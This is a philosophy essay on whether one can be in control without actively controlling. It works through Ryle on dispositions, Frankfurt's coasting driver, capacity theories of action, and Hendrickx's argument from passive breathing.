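# Dispositional and occurrent control: whether one can be in control without controlling

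## The difference between being in control and controlling

Control can mean either the power to make something go as one intends or the use of that power. Philosophers of action, who study how what people do differs from what merely happens to them, treat control as basic. Shepherd, in *The Contours of Control*, holds that a being unable to exercise control over anything is not an agent, and so cannot act intentionally or responsibly. A person can have the power without using it. Occurrent control is control that a person exercises by influencing how something is going now. Dispositional control is control that a person has by being able and ready to influence something, whether or not they are doing so. Philosophers disagree about whether such readiness is enough for control, and the answer matters for anyone whose job is to watch over something that mostly runs by itself.

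A driver steering through a bend watches the edge of the road and changes the car's path by turning the wheel and easing off the accelerator. A teacher reading at her desk while her class works quietly gives no instructions and hardly looks up, but if two boys at the back began to fight, she would hear them, and a word from her would stop it. Most people would say that the driver is in control of the car and the teacher is in control of the class. The phrase describes what the driver is doing, but it seems to describe only what the teacher would do if the class needed it.

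A teacher who keeps order merely by being visible is already influencing the class. But suppose the children are absorbed in their work and would be just as quiet without her. If she is in control, her being in control cannot consist in any effect she is having on them. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gives a well-known example of a driver in the same position, who coasts downhill, content with the car's course.

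### Dispositions

A disposition is a property that a thing has because of how it would behave in certain circumstances. The stock example is fragility. A wine glass in a cupboard is fragile even while nothing is happening to it, and it may stay fragile for a century without breaking. Philosophers usually describe a disposition by two events, a trigger (or stimulus) and the manifestation it sets off. In *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, McKitrick (1999) says that for the glass, striking is the circumstance and shattering is the manifestation.

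It is not obvious how an event that never happens can make something true of a glass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) recounts that Rudolf Carnap tried to do without such events. His rule for "soluble" covered only objects that someone had put into water, and counted them as soluble if and only if they dissolved. The rule doesn't determine whether a lump of sugar that has stayed dry is soluble. A similar rule for control would cover only classes that had misbehaved, so it wouldn't determine whether a quiet class was under control.

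Philosophers turned to conditionals to analyze dispositions. On the simple conditional analysis, a thing is disposed to do M when S happens just in case it would do M if S happened. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis 1997) states this more carefully: x is disposed at time *t* to give response *r* to stimulus *s* if and only if, were x to undergo *s* at *t*, x would give *r*. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine all endorsed some version. Lewis calls the analysis false because a thing can gain or lose a disposition at the moment it is tested (a fink). Others have added that something outside the thing can block the manifestation (a mask). Lewis still keeps the analysis as a rough generalization, since fragile things mostly do break when struck.

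Even as a rough guide, it needs a definite trigger S and a definite manifestation M, and these are hard to specify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether twisting or shaking a fragile thing counts as a trigger, as well as striking it, and whether the collapse of a house of cards counts as a manifestation. Who counts as being in control depends on the choice of trigger. If the trigger is trouble in the classroom, the teacher is in control only if she would act when trouble came. A colleague too absorbed in his novel to hear the fight is not in control, and neither is one who would hear it but not bother to act. But if the trigger is the teacher's own attempt to restore order, both colleagues are in control, since the class would obey them if they tried. Shepherd includes the attempt in his account, measuring agents' control by how they would fare across circumstances in which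 they have the relevant intention and try to carry it out. The definition of dispositional control above is stricter because it requires a person to be ready to act as well as able to.

One way around the difficulty is to drop triggers. Vetter, in *Dispositions without Conditionals*, proposes that the manifestation alone marks out a disposition, and that having a disposition is closer to a possibility than to a conditional, so a fragile vase is one that can easily break. On that model, the teacher's control would consist in her being easily able to affect how the class goes. But the novel-reading colleague would then again count as being in control, provided he could easily stop the fight once he noticed it.

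### Occurrences

An occurrence is something that goes on at a particular time, such as a sneeze, a flash of light or a turn of the wheel. The contrast with dispositions entered the modern philosophy of mind mainly through Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949), which argued against the picture of the mind as a private theatre of hidden events. Ryle points out that a cow is a ruminant even when it is not ruminating. Similarly, saying that a man knows something describes what he can do when the need arises, not an event. Grammar gives a rough test, since we can say that someone ran for two minutes, stopped, and started again after a rest, but not that someone knew a fact that way.

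"Control" has uses on both sides of the test, which causes a good deal of confusion. "She is controlling the skid" reports an episode, but "she controls the company" does not, since it can be true of a majority shareholder who is asleep. Ryle noticed the same double use in "smoke a cigarette", which can describe what a man is doing now or what he habitually does.

Ryle also noticed that many dispositions have no single kind of manifestation. A baker can be baking, but nobody says a grocer is "grocing"; the grocer weighs tea or wraps butter. Similarly, a teacher controls a class by glancing at a child, giving a warning, or moving someone to another seat. Someone who searched the quiet half-hour for a special act of controlling would not find it, and Ryle would think it a mistake to conclude that the act must be happening unseen in the teacher's head.

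His examples also show that being in control takes more than having a skill. A sleeping man still knows French, although he would not answer a question in it. A teacher asleep at her desk still knows how to manage a class, but hardly anyone would say that she is in control of the class in front of her. Being in control is a disposition tied to a particular object and to the present moment.

Ryle thought that some words for the mind describe both a disposition and an occurrence. He called "ready", "careful" and "on the look out" semi-dispositional, semi-episodic. His careful driver is prepared for a runaway donkey even though he has not foreseen one. His readiness would show in what he did if the donkey appeared, but it also shows in how he talks and handles the controls while the road is empty. The wine glass in its cupboard, by contrast, does nothing that shows its fragility. Because the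 driver's readiness affects the car's speed and position, some of what looks like merely standing by is already influence over the car.

Ryle's followers and critics had both assumed that if a state is a disposition, it cannot also be something that is happening. In *Dispositions and Occurrences*, Alston (1971) called this the Exclusiveness Principle and rejected it. He argued that a thing can have features that a concept of it leaves out. A person's concept of an oak may include nothing about how sap moves through the tree, but oaks still have a system for moving sap. Likewise, a concept that mentions only what someone would do may pick out a state in which a good deal is happening. Alston suggested treating two descriptions as describing one state when they make no difference to the causal interactions the thing can enter into. By this standard, a window's fragility and the crystal structure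 behind it are one state. He admitted that he had not shown this to be the best way of counting states, only a reasonable one.

Two of Alston's examples come close to control. In the first, a man building a bookcase with his mind on the job is disposed at one moment to steady a board if it slips, and at another to correct his hammering if he strikes a nail badly. His attention over an afternoon is a series of such dispositions, which he acquires and loses as he works, and Alston counts such a series as a process. In the second, a person deliberately gets ready for a blow and so brings about their own readiness to duck.

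The reading teacher may be like the builder. She may be half listening to the back row, and what she is prepared to do may change as the children move from one exercise to the next. If so, something is going on in the teacher, but occurrent control requires an influence on the class. Alston's argument shows that readiness can be an occurrence. It does not show that readiness is occurrent control, because a person can be actively ready to intervene and still have no effect on what she is watching.

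### Having control and exercising it

Shepherd defines exercising control and possessing it separately. An agent exercises control when their intention causes behaviour that fits it. An agent possesses control when they are flexible enough to be "poised to handle" whatever might get in the way. The driver in the bend fits the first definition and the teacher fits the second. Being in control is therefore a state that can last a whole journey, while controlling is an activity that fills only parts of it.

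A person can exercise control only if they possess it. Shepherd imagines a hopeless baseball player, Frankie, who shuts his eyes, intends to hit a home run, swings hard and hits one. Frankie's intention caused the swing and the swing caused the home run, but Shepherd denies that the home run was an exercise of control. If the ball had come in an inch higher, Frankie would probably have missed. On Shepherd's final definition, a success is an exercise of control only if it came about in the way that the agent's successes normally do across a range of similar circumstances. Influence is not control unless a standing capacity lies behind it, even when it produces exactly what the person wanted.

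This leaves open whether the standing capacity, without any influence, already amounts to control of the thing in question. Buehler, in *Flexible Occurrent Control*, says in a footnote that the control he is writing about, the kind a pianist adjusts by shifting her attention as she plays, is occurrent because it is "not merely dispositional". This suggests that occurrent control can be dispositional too. The driver in the bend has both kinds, since she would brake for a donkey and is using part of that disposition, and nobody doubts that she controls the car. The dispute is about people who have the disposition and are not using it.

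Ordinary speech does not settle whether someone can be in control without controlling. People readily call the teacher "in control", but Shepherd warns that everyday talk about how much control someone has is loose and often assumes normal circumstances without saying so. "In control" may also mean only that things are going well and that she is the person responsible for them.

### Three ways of not controlling

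People who are not currently controlling something may be related to it in very different ways, and saying that they "can" control it tends to hide these differences.

The teacher at her desk is standing by. She is exerting no influence now, but she has the means to act, would notice the need, and would act in time.

Suppose instead that she has gone to the dentist. Before leaving, she set a task that the children enjoy and put the two fighters at opposite ends of the room, and the class is quiet because she did so. Her earlier arrangements still influence the class, but if a fight broke out now, she would neither know of it nor be able to stop it, so the conditional that was true of her at the desk is now false. People often say that someone in this position still has things under control, and they may mean only that she did her controlling earlier. Many real cases combine advance arrangement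 with the ability to intervene, since a teacher who plans a lesson well usually stays to watch it.

The third relation is weaker than the other two. A passenger who has never driven could take lessons, and a qualified driver with no car could buy one. Ryle lists several things that people mean by "can swim": John Doe can because he has learned and not forgotten, Richard Roe can if he is willing to learn, and a woman can because her doctor has lifted a ban. Richard Roe's kind of "can" doesn't help someone who is drowning today. Yet a loose conditional is true of him, that if he set about swimming he would eventually succeed, and a similar one is true of the passenger and the car. The date in Lewis's formula excludes such cases, because a thing's disposition at *t* depends on how the thing, as it is at *t*, would respond if the trigger came at *t*. Glassblowers anneal a new joint to make it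 less fragile, but until they do, it remains just as fragile, however easily they could change it.

No sharp line separates being ready from being able to get ready. A driver whose hands are in her lap needs a moment to take the wheel, and one who has climbed into the back seat needs longer. Whether the delay matters depends on how fast things can go wrong. The teacher can safely finish her sentence before she looks up, but a driver may have only a second or two to react to a donkey in the road.

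Similar distinctions are made for machines that act by themselves. A human is *in the loop* when taking part in each decision, *on the loop* when able to override a system that decides by itself, and *off the loop* when nobody can intervene after launch. Someone on the loop is supposed to be standing by, like the teacher at her desk. Those who set up and launch a system and are then off the loop have arranged things beforehand. An operator who has an override button but has never learned when to press it may be on the loop in name, but is roughly in the position of the passenger in the car, able to acquire the means of control but not yet having them. All of them might say that the system is under their control, but they would be claiming different things. Which of these relations, if any, is control?

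## Control as readiness to intervene

Most philosophers who think that standing by is already a form of control reached that view while trying to explain what makes a bodily movement an action rather than something that merely happens to the person. Raising an arm to bid at an auction is an action, but if a neighbour's elbow knocks the arm upward, the bidder has not acted. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that someone flips a switch intentionally only if a reason of theirs caused it, where a reason is a wish (to light the room, say) together with a belief (that flipping the switch will light it). Others replace the wish and belief with a single mental state, an intention. In the strongest form of these causal theories of action, a movement is an action if and only if it has the right sort of mental cause.

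### Causes that work by accident

Davidson himself described a problem for the "if" half. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would do it. This want and belief so unnerve him that his hold loosens, though he neither chose to let go nor did so intentionally. In later versions, the climber already intends to drop his friend, and his horror at this intention makes him tremble and lose the rope. In both cases, a mental state of the right kind causes the movement that would fulfil it, yet the movement happens to him. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

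A causal chain can also deviate after the agent has acted. A gunman shoots at an enemy and misses, the shot wakes a herd of wild pigs, and the pigs trample the enemy to death. The gunman's intention caused the death he wanted, but hardly anyone would say that he killed the man intentionally.

Causal theorists have tried to specify how an intention must cause an action. Alfred Mele and Paul Moser require the agent to follow a plan contained in the intention, so the gunman fails to meet this condition because he planned for the bullet to kill the victim. Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, objects that this replaces the original intention with a more detailed one, and that some new accident will always fit the new plan. If the plan is to shoot the victim in the chest, the victim might be wearing a bulletproof vest, fall over from the impact and land fatally on a knife. Even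 a perfect match with the plan is not enough. In another of Di Nucci's cases, Ian's bullet follows exactly the path he planned and kills Jen, but only because an invisible superhero took hold of it halfway and steered it along that path.

Markus Schlosser proposed instead that the climber's intention doesn't cause the movement *in virtue of its content*, because it does so through nervousness, which has no content. Di Nucci replies that the content matters a good deal, because an intention to kill a fellow climber is likely to make a decent person nervous, while an intention to have a drink after the climb is not.

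Di Nucci explains the cases of the climber, the gunman and Ian by saying that all three lack control. He admits that this alone doesn't refute causal theories, since a causal theory might explain in its own way why control seems to matter. Shepherd's theory does so by requiring a success to come about in the way the agent's successes normally do. Frankfurt instead gave up looking for the right cause.

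### Frankfurt's reply

Frankfurt published his account in 1978 and reprinted it as *The problem of action* (1988). He denies that having any particular causal history is part of what makes something an action, though he doesn't deny that actions have causes. *The Coast is Not Clear* (Carter, 2023) sets out Frankfurt's complaints against the causal approach. If only their pasts distinguished actions from happenings, the two might be exactly alike while they were going on, and a person could know that she was acting only by knowing how her movement had started, not by being aware of what was going on at the time. Frankfurt therefore looks at how the person is related to the movement while it is under way.

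He begins with purposive behaviour, which need not be anyone's action. Behaviour is purposive when its course is open to adjustments that compensate for interference, and when the explanation of the interference does not also explain the adjustments. A marble rolling down a gutter may ride up one side and return to the middle, but its speed and the shape of the gutter explain both movements, so nothing is correcting its course. When a gust pushes a cyclist towards the kerb and she steers back, the weather explains the swerve but not the correction, which requires a separate mechanism that responds to the swerve.

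A mechanism can guide a movement without the person guiding it. Pupils widen when the light fades, and this is purposive in Frankfurt's sense, but nobody widens their own pupils. For a movement to be an action, the agent must be the one guiding it. Frankfurt says that when we act, the activity of the mechanism *is* our guidance of our behaviour, so we don't need a further act to guide the mechanism, and then another to guide that act. Guidance doesn't require human powers of reflection either. A spider crossing a table controls its legs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Frankfurt, describes this as a low-level kind of active doing. Frankfurt leaves rather open which mechanisms count as the agent's own, and his successors still disagree about it.

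Frankfurt's last step is to say that the mechanism need only be ready to intervene, not constantly at work. In his example, a driver's car is coasting downhill under gravity alone, and he never intervenes because he is happy with its speed and direction. Frankfurt says the car's movement is still under the driver's guidance because he "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and was in a position to do so more or less effectively. Likewise, a bodily movement can be purposive even if the mechanism that stands ready to correct it is never triggered, because that mechanism would affect the movement if it began to go wrong.

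Frankfurt's driver is both willing and able to intervene, but later statements of the view tend to require only the ability. *Agentially Controlled Action*, which goes on to criticize the whole family of views, states the core claim of this capacity view as follows: a movement is an agentially controlled action if and only if the agent has the capacity to intervene in it so as to make success more likely when success is under threat. A teacher who could stop a fight if she heard one, but wouldn't bother to, meets this condition even though she is not prepared to intervene in the ordinary sense of Frankfurt's words.

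Di Nucci gives a reason for wanting a kind of control that a person can have without exercising it. If controlling were always something a person does, a theory that explained action by control would be explaining action by action. This is a fair concern, but it doesn't show that readiness to intervene is enough for control. A causal theorist could avoid the same circularity by treating control as a process of small corrections that are not themselves actions.

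### Later versions

Zhu, in *Passive action and causalism* (2004), applied Frankfurt's idea to "passive actions", mostly emotional behaviour. A fan who leaps up cheering when her team wins did not set out to cheer and may never adjust her behaviour, but she could restrain it. Zhu describes action as a relation of guiding and controlling between an agent and their bodily movements. Underlying structures in the agent, and the functions they support, are supposed to explain this relation without a special power of "agent causation". Zhu leaves Frankfurt's conditions largely unchanged but adds a class of behaviour that begins without an intention and still seems to be the person's own doing.

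Helen Steward (2012) starts from the idea that agents settle things, such as whether a certain movement occurs. When she dances, she makes many movements without conscious supervision, including some she would have liked to make differently. They are still hers to settle, because throughout the dance she can prevent, stop or reverse them, or change their direction and speed. Frankfurt's adjustments keep behaviour on course, whereas Steward's power includes stopping it altogether. She also thinks that settling is impossible in a deterministic world, where earlier events fix everything that happens. Di Nucci prefers to avoid this commitment. He suggests that one way to develop guidance is to treat the ability to intervene as a disposition or a set of dispositions, since a thing can have a disposition that it never manifests whether or not determinism is true.

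Yair Levy's 2013 definition is the most exact one from the capacity view. He is a different person from Neil Levy, whose name is more familiar in this field.

Levy holds that, necessarily, a person is performing an action at a given time if and only if she then has both the capacity and the opportunity to intentionally stop the bodily movements it involves and to intentionally continue them. Frankfurt asks only whether the agent could correct a movement, while Levy asks whether she could intentionally stop it and whether she could intentionally keep it going. He takes intentional action as basic and uses it to explain lesser kinds of doing, such as walking absent-mindedly or brushing one's teeth out of habit. His formula therefore can't also explain what intentional action is.

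Di Nucci adds a condition about knowledge. Suppose a man dials an unfamiliar number shown on his phone and reaches a friend, who was given the number only yesterday. He did not call his friend intentionally, but he would have if he had recognized the number, even if his fingers had moved in exactly the same way. On Di Nucci's account, a movement is an intentional action under a description if and only if the agent has the capacity to intervene when its success is threatened, and can reasonably be expected to know or find out about the movement under that description.

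The added condition seems too easy to meet. A cook who spoons salt into the custard by mistake, from a clearly labelled jar, could reasonably be expected to notice and could stop at once, but she is not salting the custard intentionally.

### Why habits are ours

Pollard (2002), in *Habits in action*, uses the power to intervene to explain why habits belong to the people who have them. Habitual behaviour resembles a reflex in that it is automatic, and neither deliberation nor trying sets it off. But if a British driver gets off the ferry at Calais and keeps driving on the left, people will blame him and won't accept "it's a habit of mine" as a justification. Pollard borrows P. F. Strawson's idea that resentment and gratitude make sense only towards someone who is responsible. He separates habits from compulsions on the grounds that these attitudes fade when we learn that a person can't do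 anything about what they are doing, as with a nervous tic.

Pollard develops the idea of "being able to do something about it" into rational intervention control. An agent has this control when she can both tell when there is good reason to step in and then step in suitably. On his usual walk to work, Pollard may take an umbrella or step around a crowd while still exercising the habit. If floods have closed his workplace, he should abandon the walk. Someone who is able to do these things but fails to is negligent. Pollard adds that people have some control over the habits themselves, since they can cultivate a new one or work at losing an old one.

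Pollard says that an agent is in control as long as she is attentive and can intervene. His requirement that she be able to notice trouble distinguishes the two bad teachers described earlier. On this definition, the teacher too absorbed in his novel to hear a fight is not in control, because he is not attentive. The teacher who hears the fight and stays in his chair is in control but fails to use it, which fits how most parents would speak to him afterwards.

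Pollard also insists that the coasting car is a real case of control, not just an analogy for control of the body. His definition does not limit what an agent can control. A footballer can control a ball he is guarding but not touching, and a child-minder can control the children while reading a book in the same room or listening from another room on a baby alarm.

### The climber and the driver

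The climber and the driver pose opposite problems for a causal theory. The climber has the right mental cause but doesn't act, while the driver seems to be acting although he does nothing to the car. The capacity view handles both cases with one test, whether the agent can intervene. Once the trembling starts, the climber can't tighten his grip, so he has no guidance in Frankfurt's sense. He also can't stop his hands from opening, as Steward and Levy would require. The driver could brake or steer at any moment. Levy's formula fits him less well than Frankfurt's and Steward's accounts do, because it concerns bodily movements, and a man sitting still in a rolling car may be making no relevant ones.

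The verdict on the climber depends on how helpless he is. Suppose his hands loosen slowly, and he sees the rope slipping and could still catch it, but doesn't. The slipping began by accident, as before, but on the capacity view it is now under his control. I think most people would accept this, or would at least blame him for letting the rope go.

 

The capacity view is right that the time of the movement matters here. We can't tell from how the slipping started whether the climber could have done anything about it once it was under way.

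### Does an intention keep the car coasting?

Mele thinks that a causal theory can account for the driver, whom he calls Al. Al could hardly be satisfied with the car's speed and direction unless he had some desire or intention about where it was going. Mele therefore argued in 1997 that we can safely say Al intends to coast and is coasting because he intends to, in the ordinary causal sense of "because". Normally, Al would not have coasted if he had not wanted or intended to. On this reading, a standing intention sustains the coasting all the way down the hill, so the case no longer shows that there can be control without causal influence.

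Zhu answers, in a passage Di Nucci quotes, that Al may well have such an intention without its being a cause. Saying that Al lets the car roll because he wants to gives his reason, and some philosophers hold that explanations by reasons are not causal. *Agentially Controlled Action* also reports Zhu's point that standing intentions might undermine the success of actions like this one. Presumably the worry is that an intention that kept influencing Al's movements would lead him to interfere when the car was already rolling as he wanted. Mele could reply that an intention to coast is an intention to leave the controls alone.

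Zhu's point about reasons shows that the causal reading is optional, but not that it is wrong. Mele says that Al would not have coasted if he had not wanted to. Frankfurt would agree, since a driver who is ready to intervene will brake when he is no longer content to coast. The two sides differ over whether this dependence is causal. Gravity moves the car, and Al's intention explains at most why he doesn't interfere.

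Di Nucci argues that to refute Frankfurt, Mele must show that coasting *requires* an intention to coast, not just that Al might have one. Al may intend only to get home, and leave the car alone because coasting does not get in the way. Di Nucci also draws on Carolina Sartorio's argument that a bystander who fails to jump in to save a drowning child does so because he did not form an intention to jump in, not because he formed an intention to stay out. If coasting is an omission to steer, then Al's lack of an intention to steer explains it. Di Nucci still allows that Al may need an intention to get home in order to be ready to intervene. His readiness may therefore depend on a mental state, though not on one that is affecting the car.

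Carter describes two further cases from Mele, each aimed at one half of Frankfurt's condition. In one, Al intends to intervene if necessary, but a mind-reading demon would paralyze him if he decided to. Al coasts contentedly and the demon never acts. Mele concludes that the coasting is purposive even though Al is in no position to intervene. The demon is a fink because it would remove Al's ability to intervene just when he decided to use it. The case also resembles Frankfurt's own 1969 case of Black, who stands ready to make Jones do what Jones does anyway. Di Nucci argues that Frankfurt cannot keep both that case and his account of guidance.

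In the other case, Al is reckless. He has decided to coast no matter what, so he is not prepared to intervene, but Mele thinks he is still coasting purposively. Carter answers that "prepared" need only mean "able". If Al's family formed a human barrier across the road, he might brake despite his earlier decision.

This saves the capacity view, but only by weakening Frankfurt's word "prepared" to mean "able". A man who would brake for his family was readier to intervene than he thought. If Al really would have driven on, he was able to intervene but not ready to. Reckless Al therefore has control if ability is enough for it, but he lacks dispositional control in the sense that requires a person to be ready as well as able.

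### Action, intentional action and control

Frankfurt, Zhu, Steward and Levy offer their conditions as accounts of action. Frankfurt, Steward and Levy all allow for actions that are not intentional, such as fiddling with one's hair, so a movement can meet their conditions even if the person did not intend it. Di Nucci uses his knowledge condition to pick out intentional action. Pollard defines control and argues that having control over a piece of behaviour is sufficient for being responsible for it, which in turn makes the behaviour an action.

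*On action and integration* finds two contrasts in Frankfurt's statement of the problem of action. One is between action and mere motion, and the other is between motions that I bring about as a whole individual and motions in my body that I do not personally cause. Frankfurt's remarks about pupils bear on the second contrast. They help explain whose movement it is, which is not obviously the same as explaining what makes it an action.

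In *A Non-Causal Account of Agential Control*, Baril (2020) argues that recent non-causal theories appear to have no account of what it is for an agent to control her behaviour. To provide one, he starts from another idea of Frankfurt's, that people are active when they endorse the desires that move them. He requires only a disposition to endorse them, partly because requiring actual endorsement leads to a regress.

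The difference between control and action is clearest when the thing controlled is outside the agent's body. If Pollard is right, the child-minder with the book controls the children, but their playing is not the child-minder's action. Pollard can say this because the actions he counts as habitual always involve the agent's own body. A person could therefore accept that readiness gives the teacher control of her class but deny that readiness makes a bodily movement her action. Breathing is a test of whether the capacity view can keep both claims, because people can take over their breathing at any moment but usually leave it to the body.

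## Whether readiness is enough: the argument from breathing

Someone absorbed in a film keeps breathing without thinking about it. She could hold her breath or take a slow, deep one, but she does neither. In *Agentially Controlled Action* (2023), Malte Hendrickx uses cases like this to argue that being able to intervene in a movement is not enough to make it a person's action or put it under her control.

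Sensors in the brainstem and beside large arteries in the chest and neck monitor the state of the blood, mainly its carbon dioxide level. If that state drifts too far from normal, a centre in the brainstem adjusts the depth and rhythm of breathing through the diaphragm and the muscles of the abdomen and rib cage. Hendrickx calls this passive breathing. People breathe actively when they catch their breath after a run or pause for effect in a speech. Active breathing uses the same muscles and often information from the same sensors, which people experience as feeling out of breath. But it also uses the motor cortex, a brain area involved in voluntary movement.

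Feeling breathless matters because it prompts a person who is short of oxygen to take deliberate deep breaths. The capacity view requires this kind of helpful intervention.

1. Suppose that a movement is an action under the agent's control whenever the agent can intervene in it so as to make success more likely when success is under threat.
2. A person can intervene in her passive breathing in this way.
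3. Her passive breathing is therefore an action under her control.
4. But passive breathing is neither her action nor under her control, because a subsystem of her body runs it.
5. The supposition in step 1 is therefore false.

The same argument applies to other versions of the capacity view. People can stop and continue their breathing at will, as Levy requires, and we can reasonably expect them to know that they are breathing, as Di Nucci requires. Blinking, swallowing and keeping one's posture would also serve as examples.

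Helen Steward had accepted much the same objection ten years earlier, in *Responses* (Steward 2013), after Christos Douskos pointed out that her account also covered breathing. She agreed that "a purely modal strategy will not work", meaning one that looks only at what the agent could do. She compared the hand tremor of Parkinson's disease with absent-minded tapping to music. A person can stop the tapping but not the tremor. She now thought this was only part of the difference, because the tapping is "being controlled already". Someone who fiddles with her necklace reaches for it and handles it quite finely, even if she doesn't know that she is doing it. Steward suggested that such movements are "meant" in some weaker sense than intended, and admitted that she did not yet have an account of that sense. She still held that an agent must be able to refrain from what she is doing, under some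 description of it, but she no longer claimed that such abilities are enough.

### Could breathing be an action after all?

A capacity theorist could accept step 3 and say that breathing is something we do all day. Hendrickx thinks this has unacceptable consequences. Breathing goes on until death, so we would never stop acting, even in a deep sleep. A swimmer who has nearly drowned temporarily loses the power to override her breathing, so her permanent action would presumably pause until the power came back. The brainstem and spinal cord can also produce passive breathing by themselves. If having the power to intervene were enough, adding that power would turn this breathing into an action, even if the person never used the power.

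A capacity theorist can answer the point about sleep by denying that a sleeper has the capacity to intervene while she sleeps, since she has to wake first. The point about unused power is harder to answer, because an unused power makes no difference to what the brainstem does.

Di Nucci and Levy both try to exclude such movements by pointing to the limits of our control over them. Di Nucci wrote in 2008 that we cannot avoid breathing for good, and Levy that people can refrain from blinking only for a time. Hendrickx answers that many actions have limits too. Raising an arm is an action even though nobody can hold one up indefinitely, and this example is enough to make the point. Hendrickx adds that some automatic movements have no such limit. People with phagophobia, a fear of swallowing that often follows a traumatic event, avoid swallowing for long stretches. Hendrickx also suggests that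 a determined person could take over their posture permanently, but this is a guess, and it is hard to see how they would manage it while asleep.

A capacity theorist could also reject step 2 by saying that active breathing replaces passive breathing instead of intervening in it. Hendrickx replies that the two kinds of breathing can share their goal, information and muscles, so only their causes distinguish them, and capacity theorists are committed to not explaining action by its causal history. This reply is slightly too strong, because Frankfurt ruled out only earlier causes, not mechanisms at work during the movement. But if a new cause makes a new movement, a driver who brakes ends her coasting and begins something else instead of intervening in it. Frankfurt's own example would then no longer be a case of being able to intervene.

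Hendrickx also considers requiring the agent to be aware of her power to intervene. Most drivers changing gear are not thinking about how they would correct a slip of the hand, so requiring present awareness would exclude gear changes. If the agent only needs to be able to become aware of this power when she wants to, breathing also meets the condition.

### Not an action, but perhaps under control

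Step 4 contains two claims, that passive breathing is not the person's action and that it is not under her control. Hendrickx defends them together, on the grounds that most philosophers care about control because it may explain action. But someone could accept one claim and reject the other.

Few people would dispute the claim about action. Even Di Nucci and Levy treat breathing or blinking as mere behaviour. But it can't be enough to say that a bodily subsystem runs the process, because subsystems also run large parts of actions. Walking, swimming and tying shoelaces are stereotyped and automatic, as Buehler remarks in *Flexible Occurrent Control*, but they are still things that people do. In a 1998 experiment by Fourneret and Jeannerod, people moved a pen in a straight line towards a target while seeing only its trace on a screen. On some trials the experimenters distorted the trace, and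 when the distortion was small, people corrected for it without noticing that they had done so. Moving the pen was still their action. The philosopher Lieke Asma, a critic of both guidance theories and causal theories, says that such corrections make sense only given the person's intention to reach the target. The film-goer's breathing is different because it serves no intention of hers.

The claim about control is weaker. A subsystem's control of the breath need not exclude the person's. A thermostat controls a room's temperature, and so does the householder who can turn it up. A waking adult has a power over her breathing that she lacks over her digestion, and the swimmer who nearly drowned has lost that power for a time. A child who gives herself away in hide-and-seek by panting could have breathed more quietly, but she could not have stopped her stomach from rumbling. Hendrickx even writes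 that agents have "a capacity of control over passive breathing".

The film-goer has dispositional control over her breath if she would notice that she was short of breath and respond, whether or not her breathing is her action. Hendrickx could reply that a capacity for control is no more control than a capacity for speech is speech. That is right about occurrent control, which she is not exercising over her breath, but it doesn't show that she lacks dispositional control.

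Accepting the breathing case in this way creates a problem for Di Nucci, who builds his account on the intuition that control identifies agency. If a person can have control over a movement of her own body that is not her action, then having control doesn't identify agency. The teacher can still have control of her class, but Frankfurt's explanation of action needs something more.

### What a capacity theorist could add

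Monitoring is an obvious candidate for the further condition. Pollard already requires the agent to be attentive, and the film-goer is not attending to her breath; her body alerts her if something goes wrong. But requiring monitoring would also exclude much of what capacity theorists wanted to include. People who apologize for fiddling with their jewellery often say they hadn't realized they were doing it, so they can hardly have been monitoring their fingers.

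It is also unclear whether monitoring would be enough. Hendrickx claims that merely attending to one's breath forces one to breathe actively, so nobody could monitor a passive breath. The support for this claim is largely introspective, and some meditation teachers ask people to observe the breath without changing it. If anyone succeeds, she is watching a process she could take over at any moment, much as the coasting driver does, but the breaths would still seem to be her body's doing.

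A capacity theorist might instead require the agent to have a policy of letting the process run. The coasting driver has decided to leave the car alone, whereas hardly anyone has decided to leave breathing to the brainstem. But a singer might resolve to stop managing her breath between songs. Her resolution would explain why she didn't intervene, and we could blame her if not intervening turned out badly, but it would not make each later breath something she did. She would also still have the policy while asleep, when she could not act on it.

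Asma describes a case that counts against both additions. A physiotherapist moves a patient's arm up and down, holding it loosely enough that he could stop her. He may be watching closely, and he may have decided to let her continue, but she is the one moving his arm. Asma argues that the conditions capacity theorists have actually proposed don't help either. The patient knows about the movement, so Di Nucci's knowledge condition doesn't exclude it. Pollard holds that habits are the agent's own because they are part of the agent's nature and history, but a patient who has come every week for years has a history with this movement too. Asma says that a theorist who replies that one of the patient's intentions must be producing the movement has returned to a causal theory.

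Baril's requirement that agents be disposed to endorse the desires that move them may handle breathing better. No desire moves the film-goer's diaphragm, so she has nothing to endorse. But it may be equally hard to find a desire behind absent-minded tapping.

In both the breathing and physiotherapist cases, something else is already guiding the movement. Nothing guides the coasting car, since gravity does not correct its course. A capacity theorist could therefore say that readiness makes a movement the agent's own only when no other person or mechanism is guiding it. This gets all these cases right, but the theorist would have to concede to Hendrickx that what is actually causing the movement matters. As a condition on control, the rule would be too strict, because it implies that a driving instructor with her own brake pedal has no control over the car while the pupil steers, when surely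 she has some.

The theorist could identify the agent with the executive system, the part of the mind that coordinates other psychological processes, but this would exclude the film-goer's breathing only if that system has to be at work. *On action and integration* appeals to the executive system to explain the kind of integration characteristic of human action. The respiratory centre is not part of that system. But the executive system is still ready to intervene while the film-goer breathes, so if readiness is enough, her breathing is not excluded.

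### Control as constant small interventions

Hendrickx concludes that a person controls a movement only while she is intervening in it, mostly in ways too small for an onlooker to see. Unlike the older causal theorists, Hendrickx looks at what the person contributes while the movement is under way, and draws on three philosophers who describe this contribution differently. Wayne Wu starts from the fact that even a simple action can be done in many ways. A person can pick up a glass, for example, with either hand and any of several grips. Wu thinks attention selects among these ways, and an intention keeps directing attention as the movement proceeds. Buehler thinks attention is only one form of control. Chandra Sripada thinks people control their actions by making a continuous series of decisions, each lasting a few hundred milliseconds.

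This accounts for the climber, whose trembling prevents any decision to hold on to the rope from taking effect. It also distinguishes the two kinds of breathing. In active breathing, a person can prolong a breath or cut it short, and her cortex is active throughout the breath.

Hendrickx argues that even the coasting driver, the apparent hard case, is active. She does nothing to the car, but she follows its speed and direction and decides, moment by moment, to leave the pedals and the wheel alone. If she closed her eyes or let her mind drift to an argument at work, she would no longer be in control.

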